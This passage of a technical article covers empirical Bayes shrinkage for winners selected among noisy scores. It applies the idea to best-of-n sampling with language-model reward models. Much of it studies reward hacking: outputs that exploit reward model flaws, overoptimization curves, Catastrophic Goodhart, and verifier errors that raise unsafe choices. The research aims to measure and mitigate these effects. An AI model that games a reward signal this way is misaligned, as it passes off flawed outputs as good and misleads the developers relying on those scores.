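The results on regret follow because most corrections change the reported value but not the choice. Andrews and colleagues explicitly take the selection rule as given and evaluate only its result. Linear shrinkage doesn't affect the choice either when the noise is equal. A company that tests ten versions equally thoroughly and shrinks the results will launch the same version it would have launched anyway, with a lower forecast. Sample splitting improves the reported value but makes the choice worse.

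Shrinkage can improve the choice of item when the noise differs between items. If the prior is right, the item with the highest posterior mean has the highest expected true value, so no correction for selection can improve the choice.

The best choice also depends on its purpose. Henderson and Newton (2016), in *Making the cut*, consider researchers who want a list of the top items to study further. Ranking by raw scores fills such a list with noisy items, while ranking by posterior means favours precisely measured ones. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and one item scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.1 while another scores 3 with a noise variance of 1. Their posterior means are 1.82 and 1.50, so the first is the better item to adopt. But the chance of belonging to the true top 1% is about 5% for the first and 12% for the second, so the second is the better candidate for a list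 of possibly exceptional items. Henderson and Newton derive a ranking that maximizes the expected overlap between the reported list and the true one for any list length.

### When the winner really is far better

The web-page simulation shows how shrinkage can lower a good winner's score too much. Berman and colleagues assumed that 82% of versions have no effect and that the effects of the rest have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. With ten versions and 5,700 visitors, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 2 points. The reliability over all versions is then about 0.75, so linear shrinkage takes 2.5 points off a version that scores 10 points above the mean. But a version with no effect would almost never score so high, so this one almost certainly has a real effect, and the correct reduction is only about 0.6 points. This may be why shrinkage lost its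 advantage as the number of versions grew and each one had fewer visitors.

Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, designed Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage for this situation. Ordinary linear shrinkage uses one prior variance, τ, for all experiments. The hybrid method multiplies τ by a factor specific to each experiment, which the experiment's own result determines. With a prior mean of zero, an experiment with score z and noise variance σ² gets a prior variance of (z² + τ)/4, and the method subtracts

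4σ²z / (z² + τ + 4σ²).

The table compares the two corrections when τ and σ² both equal 1.

| Score | Subtracted with one prior variance | Subtracted by the hybrid method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.38 |

Like the limited correction for the batters, the hybrid correction never exceeds one noise standard deviation, and it approaches zero for extreme scores. It therefore leaves most of an extreme score in place, whether the item is exceptional or just lucky. If a thousand experiments all had a true effect of zero, the top one would score about 3.2 noise standard deviations. Ordinary shrinkage with the correct τ of zero would reduce that to zero, but the hybrid method would leave about 2.3.

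The simulations by Mudd and colleagues show the same trade-off. When the normal prior was correct, ordinary shrinkage was unbiased for the selected experiments and no method beat it. When the true effects had very heavy tails, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction, and the hybrid method did better than both. In a third setting, experiments had to succeed on two correlated measures, but the analysis used only one. Ordinary shrinkage corrected too much as the correlation rose. The hybrid method had less bias but a larger squared error, and its intervals were too wide.

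Meta also repeated 167 real experiments with the same treatment on new samples. The table gives the average absolute difference between the first and repeat estimates, multiplied by 1,000. The coverage of the 90% intervals comes from an earlier version of the paper, by Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025).

| Method | Average error | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1.280 | 92% |
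| One prior variance | 1.121 | 91% |
| Hybrid | 1.012 | 91% |

Ordinary shrinkage reduced the error by 12%, and the hybrid method reduced it by 21%. As with the batters, noise in the later data probably makes these improvements look smaller than they are. Neither version of the paper gives a margin of error for the differences or explains how Meta chose which experiments to repeat. The uncorrected intervals were right slightly more often than they should have been, which would be surprising if these experiments had been strongly selected for good results. The comparison may therefore be better evidence of the general benefits of shrinkage than of its accuracy for winners.

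## Discounting the reward score of a best-of-n output

Linear shrinkage needs a comparison group, and best-of-n sampling provides a natural one because all n outputs come from the same model and answer the same prompt. A developer can also sample more outputs if the budget allows. Estimating the noise is harder, because a reward model usually gives the same score when it scores an output again.

### From proxy reward to expected gold reward

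Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied the shrinkage formula to reward scores. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, so they could look up the gold reward of any output that a proxy picked. Let X be the gold reward, and suppose the proxy reward is X plus independent noise Z. Among outputs with proxy reward p,

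expected gold reward = E[X] + (p − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

where E stands for the mean and Var for the variance. The slope is the reliability, and the rest is the linear shrinkage formula already derived for batting averages, with an extra term in case the noise doesn't average zero. The formula is exact if X and Z are both normal. If X is normal and Z has some other distribution with a narrow range, it is a close approximation.

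The noise Z can include a lasting quirk of the reward model if the quirk raises some outputs' scores and lowers others' regardless of quality. The doubtful assumption is that Z is independent of quality. Under the formula, expected gold reward always rises with proxy reward, but in the experiments it eventually fell as n grew, so independent normal noise can't be the only error. Gao and colleagues used the formula to interpret their results and did not test it as a correction.

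Suppose that true quality and noise each have a variance of one across the outputs to a prompt, so the reliability is one half. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the best of 16 averages 1.41 × 1.77, or about 2.5, above the mean. The formula halves this to 1.25, so half of the apparent gain from drawing 16 outputs is noise. Under these assumptions, noise makes up the same share of the gain at every n.

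| Outputs drawn (n) | Average top score | True quality of the pick | True quality of the best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

*From Curiosity to Caution* proves that no selection method can beat the values in the last column on average when true quality is normally distributed. With this reward model, a developer needs about 100 outputs to get the quality that a perfect reward model would get from 16.

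### Estimating the reliability

The example assumes values for its variances. For a real reward model, a developer can estimate the discount using a better judge, such as careful human raters or a much larger model.

1. Draw several outputs for each of a few hundred typical prompts, and score them all with both the reward model and the better judge.
2. For each prompt, subtract the average reward score from the reward scores and the average rating from the judge's ratings.
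3. Fit a line that predicts the judge's differences from the reward model's differences. If the error is unrelated to quality, the slope is the reliability.
4. Run best-of-n on new prompts, multiply each winner's lead over the average output by the slope, and compare the results with the judge's ratings of the winners.

Random errors in the judge's ratings make the slope less precise but don't bias it. In the example above, 100 prompts with five outputs each would give the slope a standard error of about 0.025, or 0.075 if the judge's random errors had a standard deviation of 2. Errors that the judge shares with the reward model are worse because they bias the slope. If both favour long answers, length is counted as quality and the slope comes out too high.

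The second step, subtracting prompt averages, makes a large difference. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had an August 2025 version of GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from two Llama models with varying instructions, and each answer had a reference score that stood for its true quality. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all answers, but only 0.27 within prompts. About three quarters of the variance in the judge's scores, and four fifths in the reference scores, came from differences between prompts. The overall correlation therefore includes agreement about which prompts get worse answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

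From Landesberg's figures, the slope works out to roughly 0.8 when all prompts are pooled and 0.4 within prompts. A developer who skipped the second step would keep about twice as much of the winner's lead as the evidence supports. The outputs in the sample also have to resemble the ones the developer will select from. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, though the judge was no better at telling the good answers apart.

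Landesberg also used a smaller set of prompts to measure the share of the possible gain that each of five judges captured, with 0% for picking at random and 100% for always picking the best of the four answers. If quality and scores are normally distributed, this share should equal the within-prompt correlation.

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
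|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The last two columns agree well, which is encouraging for the normal model at n = 4. However, these answers came from different models and instructions. In a pilot closer to ordinary best-of-n sampling, where all the answers came from one model, the judge captured only 2% of the possible gain. The pilot had 24 prompts, so this figure is very uncertain.

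Developers more often publish a reward model's accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it puts in the same order as people do. Under the normal model, a reliability of λ corresponds to an accuracy of ½ + arcsin(√λ)/π, so a reliability of 0.5 means 75% accuracy, and 65% accuracy means a reliability of only 0.21. (Inconsistent human labels also lower accuracy, so this conversion can make a reward model look less reliable than it is.)

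The conversion is only a rough guide. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then treated each in turn as the gold standard for the others. More accurate reward models generally gave better best-of-n results, with a rank correlation of about 0.75, but some with similar accuracy gave quite different results. Tests with more responses per prompt predicted the results better, even for the same labelling budget, which is a good reason to collect several outputs per prompt in the first step.

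### Testing the discount on new data

The closest direct test of the discount selects among instructions instead of outputs. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions. Hu and Tang scored these on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. They also scored every version on 600 held-out questions.

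The noise was estimated from the question-by-question results, and the reliability from the spread of scores within each round. With 16 questions per test, the winners' average lead over the other versions differed from its held-out value by 5.0 points. Multiplying the leads by the estimated reliability reduced the difference to 0.6 points. The correction worked much better on average than in any one run, because the estimated reliability varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21.

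Comparing the four versions can't reveal an error that they all share. Hu and Tang also applied the discount to 151 complete runs that reused the same 16 questions in every round. The discount removed most of the average overstatement, but the average error in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Using posterior means to decide which versions to keep did not improve the final instructions.

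This is good evidence for the formula where an analyst can calculate the noise, but it provides little evidence about reward models, whose noise doesn't come from a limited number of test questions.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) provides a partial test on actual outputs. Two language-model judges picked the best of 4 to 40 responses, and a separate, larger model graded the picks. The average gain over a single response rose from 7.8 points with 4 responses to 17.2 with 40. If reliability were constant, the gain would grow in proportion to the expected maximum of n normal draws, reaching 16.4 points at 40, so the results show no sign that reliability fell over this range. But one of the judges came from the same model family as the grader, so shared preferences may account for some of the gain. The experiment also didn't test whether discounting the judges' scores would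 have predicted the quality of the picks.

### When the discount changes the number but not the pick

When the scores are equally noisy, linear shrinkage leaves the top output on top, as it did with the batters. Landesberg also tested a more flexible correction, an increasing curve that converts each judge's scores into predicted reference scores. It raised the overall correlation by about 23% but lowered the share of the possible gain by only 0.3 percentage points.

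The discount can still change how many outputs are worth drawing. In the example with a reliability of one half, going from 16 to 32 outputs raises the average top score by 0.43 but the average true quality of the top-scoring output by only 0.21. A developer who would pay for 16 more outputs only if they improved quality by at least 0.3 would draw them if guided by the raw scores, but not if guided by the discounted ones. The discount also matters when a developer compares the top-scoring output with an alternative, such as asking a more expensive model. These consequences follow from the formula, but none of the experiments above tested them.

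Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies empirical Bayes to differences between human raters. Some people use the whole 0–100 scale, while others rarely go below 60. For each rater, Raj fits a line that converts a reward model's score into that person's rating. The method then shrinks the line's slope and offset towards the average rater's, and shrinks them more when the person's own line is less certain. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in predicting held-out ratings from 1,394 people.

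| Conversion from reward to rating | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| Separate lines, shrunk towards the average | 23.33 |

The shrunk lines reduced the error by 8.58% compared with one common line for everyone. Most of that came from giving people their own lines, since the unshrunk versions reduced it by 7.02%. Shrinkage mattered more for people with few ratings. The shrunk lines did worse than the common line when a person had given three ratings, but better once they had given five. The unshrunk lines did better than the common line only after about 20 ratings.

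On a second dataset, of harmfulness ratings, the method cut the error by 9.66%. But it more than doubled the error in two of four tests with reward models built on other language models. Raj also proves that adjusting the scores with an upward-sloping line never changes which output best-of-n picks. As expected, accuracy on pairs of answers was 68.34% both with and without shrinkage.

Reinforcement learning depends on the size of rewards as well as their order. In this setting, *EBPO* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the average reward for each prompt towards the average for all prompts, which gives individual outputs a steadier baseline.

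### Estimating the noise in each output's score

When some scores are noisier than others, ranking by posterior mean can give a different order from ranking by raw score, as it did for the cities in El Salvador. Reward models are probably less accurate on outputs unlike those in their training data. To rerank outputs this way, a developer needs a noise estimate for each one, which a single reward score can't provide.

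One approach is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data. The five differed only in a random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers drew up to 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts and tried three ways of picking:

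- the highest mean score across the five reward models;
- the highest minimum score, so that one sceptical reward model could rule an answer out;
- the highest value of the mean minus half the variance.

The gold reward of the picks rose by up to about 30% compared with using one reward model, and by up to about 75% when the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate human disagreement. All three rules produced roughly these gains, so averaging alone probably accounts for much of the benefit. Taking disagreement among the reward models into account helped most with the mislabelled data, where picking by the mean eventually lowered gold reward as n grew and the other two rules did not.

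These five reward models differ only in their random seed. They share their training comparisons and the language model they started from, so errors from either source can make all five wrong together. Close agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that a score is accurate.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, get a noise estimate from a single reward model. Training produces one best set of weights, but many nearby sets would fit the human comparisons almost as well. Their method, called a Laplace approximation, describes this range with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. The distribution is narrow in directions where the fit quickly gets worse and wide where the data provide little information. The variance of an output's reward is then

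gᵀΣg,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights and g lists how fast the reward changes with each weight. An output tends to have a high variance if its reward depends on weights that the training data left uncertain.

Yang and colleagues also tested up to 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts. With an ordinary reward model, the gold reward of the selected answers began to fall at large n. Subtracting a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance from each score improved the results considerably, and the two penalties worked about equally well.

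Later work has reduced the computation needed for such estimates but has not made them dependable. Yang and colleagues mention a study in which ensembles that varied only a small set of added weights did about as well in best-of-n sampling as full ensembles. They also cite a finding that the members of an ensemble can be over-optimized at once, even if they differ from pretraining onwards. *RewardUQ* (2026) provides a common framework for comparing reward models that give upper and lower bounds as well as a score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compares several methods on three preference datasets. Selecting scores with ensembles or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, usually gave more reliable scores than selecting at random, but the performance of both methods varied between datasets and measures.

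### Subtracting uncertainty or taking a posterior mean

A penalty and a posterior mean both lower high, uncertain scores, but by different amounts. If the outputs' quality has mean M and variance A, the posterior mean lowers a score z with noise variance s² by (z − M) × s² / (A + s²), which grows with the score's distance above the mean. A penalty of k standard deviations subtracts ks from every score with that noise, including below-average scores, which the posterior mean would raise.

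The table compares three outputs when M is 0 and A is 1.

| Score | Noise standard deviation | Posterior mean | Penalty, k = 1 | Penalty, k = 2 | Penalty, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.38 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The output with a score of 3.0 has the highest expected quality. A penalty with k = 2 also picks it, but k = 1 picks the noisiest output and k = 3 picks the least noisy. Taking the minimum of five reward scores is similar to using a penalty with a fixed k, because the lowest of five normal draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean.

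Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the score can come close to the posterior mean. The two are equal when the multiple is (z − M)/(A + s²), which is larger for higher scores. If the noise is small and varies little, the best multiple for the top of 1,000 outputs is nearly twice that for the top of 16. This is a derivation, and neither Coste and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tried shrinking each output's score according to its own reliability.

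The penalty's success in the Bayesian experiment is surprising. Yang and colleagues' method centres the distribution of each output's reward on the ordinary reward score, so that score is already a posterior mean under the method's assumptions. If those assumptions were right, picking the highest score would give the best expected gold reward, and a penalty could only lower it. Since the penalty helped, the assumptions must have failed for some of the highest-scoring outputs. The earlier examples with a wrong prior showed that such failures do the most harm among the winners.

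A developer may still prefer a penalty when a bad output would do much more harm than a good one would do good. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proposes picking the output with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. It proves an upper limit, which holds with high probability, on how far this pick falls short of the best available output. However, a lower confidence bound is deliberately pessimistic, so a developer who reported it as the output's expected quality would usually understate that quality.

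In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train the reward model with a prior. They model the probability that a person prefers one answer to another with a beta distribution, starting from a uniform prior between 0 and 1. After one observed preference, ordinary training pushes the estimated probability towards 1. With the prior at full weight, the best estimate is 2/3, as if we added one success and one failure to the record of a player with one hit in one at-bat. The method gives the prior less weight as the input includes more examples of a person's preferences, and with 16 examples the best estimate rises to 17/18.

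The reward model also produces a confidence for each answer, but the confidence doesn't affect which of two answers is estimated to be more likely to be preferred. The shrinkage can affect which answer is picked only through what the reward model learns in training. Hong and colleagues chose the uniform prior themselves, so the shrinkage is Bayesian but not empirical Bayes. They suggest that votes from several preference models could supply a more informative prior.

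## When outputs with higher reward scores are worse

Linear shrinkage can never predict that drawing more outputs will do harm, because it always keeps the same positive fraction of the winner's lead. Neither can any other conversion in which expected quality always rises with score. If drawing more outputs lowers gold reward, expected gold reward must fall as proxy reward rises over some range of high scores.

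### The best-of-n overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues measured this fall. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as the better one. They trained the proxies on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest as a test set.

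The researchers related gold reward to the distance that selection moves outputs away from what the language model would normally write. They measured it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output, take the logarithm of its probability under the new method divided by its probability under the original model, then average over the outputs that the new method produces. For best-of-n this depends only on n. If a share u of the model's outputs score below a given output, best-of-n multiplies that output's probability by n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of this factor over the picks is

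KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. It is 1.35 for 16 outputs, 1.90 for 100, 2.43 for 1,000 and 3.16 for 60,000. The gain in gold reward closely followed the curve

gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The slope is α − 2βd, so gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Doubling d quadruples the KL divergence, which takes a great many outputs. If gold reward peaks at n = 100, the curve implies that the gain disappears at about five million.

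Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it with up to 60,000 outputs. It still fit, which is much better evidence than a good fit to data already seen. Larger proxies had a smaller β and led to higher gold rewards. More training comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter model that wrote the outputs with a 6-billion-parameter one reduced the gain from selection, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

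Gold reward falls below its initial straight line well before it peaks. If the peak is at n = 100, gold reward is already 21% below that line at n = 4 and 50% below it at the peak. Proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, so the real share of the winner's lead shrinks steadily as n grows. A reliability estimated from four outputs per prompt would therefore be too high for a hundred outputs.

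Gao and colleagues associate the α term with noise that linear shrinkage can correct for, and they expect the β term to come mostly from outputs unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. The experiment did not isolate these causes, so this explanation of the two terms is an interpretation of the curve.

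### Heavy-tailed errors and Catastrophic Goodhart

Error that has nothing to do with quality can also make gold reward rise and then fall, if the error is heavy-tailed. This means that the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study outputs whose proxy reward, the sum of true quality and error, exceeds a threshold. Best-of-n is similar, with a threshold that rises with n. They prove that as the threshold rises, the expected quality of these outputs returns to the average for all outputs, under three conditions:

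- quality and error are independent, and quality has a finite mean;
- the error is subexponential, so that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it;
- very high quality is much rarer than an equally large error, by a factor that grows faster than the threshold itself.

Suppose quality is standard normal, and the density of large errors falls as one over the fourth power of the error. Expected quality at a high score is then about four divided by the score, or 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.2 at 20. An extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, so it is weak evidence of quality. As the top score rises, the winner's expected quality approaches that of a random output but does not fall below it. The earlier table of priors showed the opposite effect because there the true values had the heavy tail.

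If quality has no upper limit, and the error is independent of quality and has a tail thinner than any exponential, expected quality keeps rising as the threshold rises.

The paper names the failure after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper mainly applies its analysis to reinforcement learning with a penalty on the KL divergence. If proxy reward is heavy-tailed and true quality is not, a model can achieve any average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and almost no gain in quality. The model produces outputs that score above some huge value t with probability c/t and otherwise behaves normally. This raises the average by at least c, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. This result doesn't require independence. Best-of-n can't do this because n fixes its KL divergence.

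Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 ordinary outputs were roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random strings were harder to classify, and a direct search for high-scoring strings found no extreme scores. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed. Such errors would not lower gold reward if they were independent of quality, so Kwa and colleagues think gold reward fell in Gao's experiment because the errors depended on quality.

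They give an example where quality is standard normal. The error has mean zero and variance four when quality lies between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every level of quality. Yet nearly all very high scores belong to mediocre outputs with large errors, because truly excellent outputs are much rarer. (The paper says that expected quality tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually tends to 1, because among mediocre outputs the best need the smallest errors. Either way it stops growing.)

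### A mixture with one per cent exploits

An exploit is an output that gets a high score through a flaw in the reward model. Suppose 99% of outputs are ordinary, with true quality and noise that are both normal with mean zero and variance one. The other 1% are exploits, with a true quality of −2 and scores centred on 4 with variance one. If p is the probability that an output with score z is an exploit, its expected quality is

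(1 − p) × z/2 − 2p.

Bayes' rule gives p from the two densities at z. The last column shows the best straight-line prediction, which a developer would get by regressing unlimited accurate ratings on scores.

| Score | Chance of being an exploit | Expected true quality | Linear shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 7.6% | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 44% | 0.25 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 82% | −1.18 | 2.08 |

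The exploits lower the slope of the line only from 0.50 to 0.42, so they are hard to detect from the estimated reliability. Expected quality is highest at a score of about 2.9. If the candidates score 3 and 5, linear shrinkage gives the 5 a higher estimate, but the correct posterior mean is higher for the 3.

The next table compares the two rules for different numbers of outputs.

| Outputs drawn (n) | Linear forecast for the top scorer | True quality of the top scorer | True quality of the output with the highest posterior mean |
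|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 1.12 | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 2.32 | −1.45 | 1.24 |

The linear forecast is right at n = 4, so a check at that size would find no error. The top scorer's quality peaks at about 0.83 near n = 13 and then falls sharply.

More flexible empirical Bayes methods don't solve this if they use only the scores. Tweedie's formula with a noise variance of one would estimate the quality of an output scoring 5 at about 3.7, even further from −1.18 than the linear estimate. These methods can't distinguish the exploits from a small group of excellent outputs with a true quality of 4, because both would produce the same distribution of scores.

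Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use a similar mixture for questions with right and wrong answers. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more variable scores, best-of-n improves at first and later gets worse. For normal scores, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at about

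n = exp[(difference in means)² / 2(difference in standard deviations)²].

The paper covers 10,000 scored responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often had larger variance.

Yano and colleagues fit a mixture of two normal distributions to each question's scores to estimate the turning point without knowing which answers are right. They assume the group with the higher mean contains the right answers. They stop sampling once they have at least 32 outputs and n has passed the estimated turning point. When the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n declined, this rule gave better accuracy with fewer outputs.

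This is close to empirical Bayes, since it estimates both groups from the scores. But the formula is very sensitive to the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores. If the means differ by 1 and right answers have a standard deviation of 1, the turning point is about 270,000 when wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, about 260 at 1.3, and about 7 at 1.5. A few dozen scores can't distinguish these cases reliably. The rule would also fail on the exploits above, which have the higher mean score, and the paper leaves such cases to future work.

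### Choosing n and the softness of selection

A developer who has true ratings for some outputs can look for the turning point directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces HedgeTune, a method for doing this that needs a sample of outputs with both proxy and true rewards.

1. Convert each proxy reward to its percentile u, between 0 and 1.
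2. Calculate the expected true reward of best-of-n by weighting the true reward at each percentile by n·u^(n−1).
3. Find the n at which this expected reward stops rising.

The method can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). When λ is zero, each output is equally likely to be picked, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. At the best λ, higher scores no longer go with higher true reward among the outputs that soft best-of-n would pick.

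Khalaf and colleagues state that expected true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, for any true reward function. This holds if true reward rises and then falls as the proxy percentile increases, but not in general. Suppose true reward is 1 between the 37th and 90th percentiles and again between the 99.90th and 99.99th, and 0 elsewhere. Expected reward then peaks near n = 3 and again near n = 2,600. A search that stops at the first peak could miss a higher one, which plotting the whole curve would show.

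Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of scores. At n of about 50 and above, soft selection with the best λ gave 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small proxies on the preferences of a larger "gold" reward model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels flipped. Tuning n or λ kept the gold reward at its peak where it would otherwise have fallen. For proxies that were misleading throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which makes the selection without using the proxy.

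*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) also finds that softening helps most when the proxy is poor. But the scale of the scores matters. With many outputs, soft best-of-n multiplies the probability of each by exp(λ × score), so an output whose score is too high by e gets exp(λe) times the weight it should. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for this reason, the loss from optimizing a proxy instead of the true reward grows exponentially with the error. In the mixture example, soft selection on raw scores from a very large sample never does better than 0.39. HedgeTune uses percentiles instead, which limits the weight of extreme scores.

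The best softness may also differ between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is for each prompt and adjusts how cautiously it selects to match. This did better than fixed settings on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. But a heavy tail can come from very good outputs as well as from errors, and the scores alone don't show which.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on safety from a simulated robot arm that chose among up to 75 candidate movements. A verifier predicted what each movement would do and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers ran 60 tasks ten times each and deliberately added errors to the verifier's predictions.

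Across all tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty verifiers and to 49.8% with a perfect one. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the faulty verifiers and to 4.5% with the perfect one. But in one task, which the researchers chose because it showed the problem clearly, violations rose from 40% with 5 candidates to 80% with 50, though each figure comes from only ten runs.

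The researchers also discarded every movement with a predicted violation. With one type of error, the number of unsafe movements that were still chosen rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A stricter safety rule can't remove these movements, because the verifier predicts no violation for them. With 75 candidates, soft selection helped modestly. It lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2% in the best case, but no single degree of softness was best for every type of error.

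### Penalising untypical outputs

If the fall in gold reward comes from outputs unlike the training data, a developer could try to detect those outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* detects them without any true ratings. Its method, called caution, trains a small network on ordinary responses from the language model to predict the reward model's internal representation of a response. The network predicts accurately only for typical responses, so caution subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward score and picks the response with the highest result.

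The paper tested caution on three sets of reasoning problems, with up to 512 responses per problem. The network was trained only on the training problems from the first set, GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of correct picks.

| Test | Rule | At the best n | At n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward score only | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| | Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| | Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 |
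| MATH-500 | Reward score only | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| | Reward minus penalty | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| | Penalty only | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward score only | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| | Reward minus penalty | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| | Penalty only | 22.9 | 22.1 |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and some of it on the harder tests. On the harder tests, ignoring the reward score and picking the most typical response worked even better. This is stronger evidence that the reward model is weak than that combining reward with typicality is useful.

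The method assumes that unusual high-scoring outputs are usually bad. One wrong answer that ranked first of 1,000 by reward score fell to 996th with the penalty, apparently because it wasn't in the required format. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better formatting. The penalty would reject an excellent but unusual answer, and it would miss an exploit that looks typical. A more accurate predictor isn't always better. The larger networks reproduced the reward model's representations more closely but gave slightly worse picks, because they also predicted unusual responses well.

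### Picking at random from the top share

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proposes a simpler change, regularised best-of-n. It draws n outputs and picks one at random from the top n/M, where M is a fixed number. With M = 10 and 1,000 outputs, it picks from the top 100. Drawing more outputs makes the cut-off more precise but doesn't make the selection more extreme.

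Regularised best-of-n has a guarantee on its win rate, the chance that the selected output is truly better than an ordinary output from the same model. Let ε be the share of pairs of ordinary outputs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order. Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as it was under the original model, so the harm from misordered pairs can grow in proportion to nε. Regularised best-of-n makes any output at most about M times as likely, which limits that harm to a multiple of Mε however large n becomes. The guarantee also includes a term of order 1/n and a term for good outputs so rare that selecting the top 1/M can't make them likely enough.

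In the mixture example, picking from the top tenth gives an average quality of about 0.95 for any large n, which is better than best-of-n at its peak. This works without identifying any exploits, because ordinary outputs greatly outnumber them in the top tenth. But M still needs tuning, because if it is too large, the method chooses among the exploits.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues object that win rates can hide how bad an output is. A response that begins with a refusal and then gives harmful instructions may beat one that gives them right away, but it is still unsafe. For safety, the expected quality of the selected output may matter more than how often it wins.

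### The labels that a posterior mean would need

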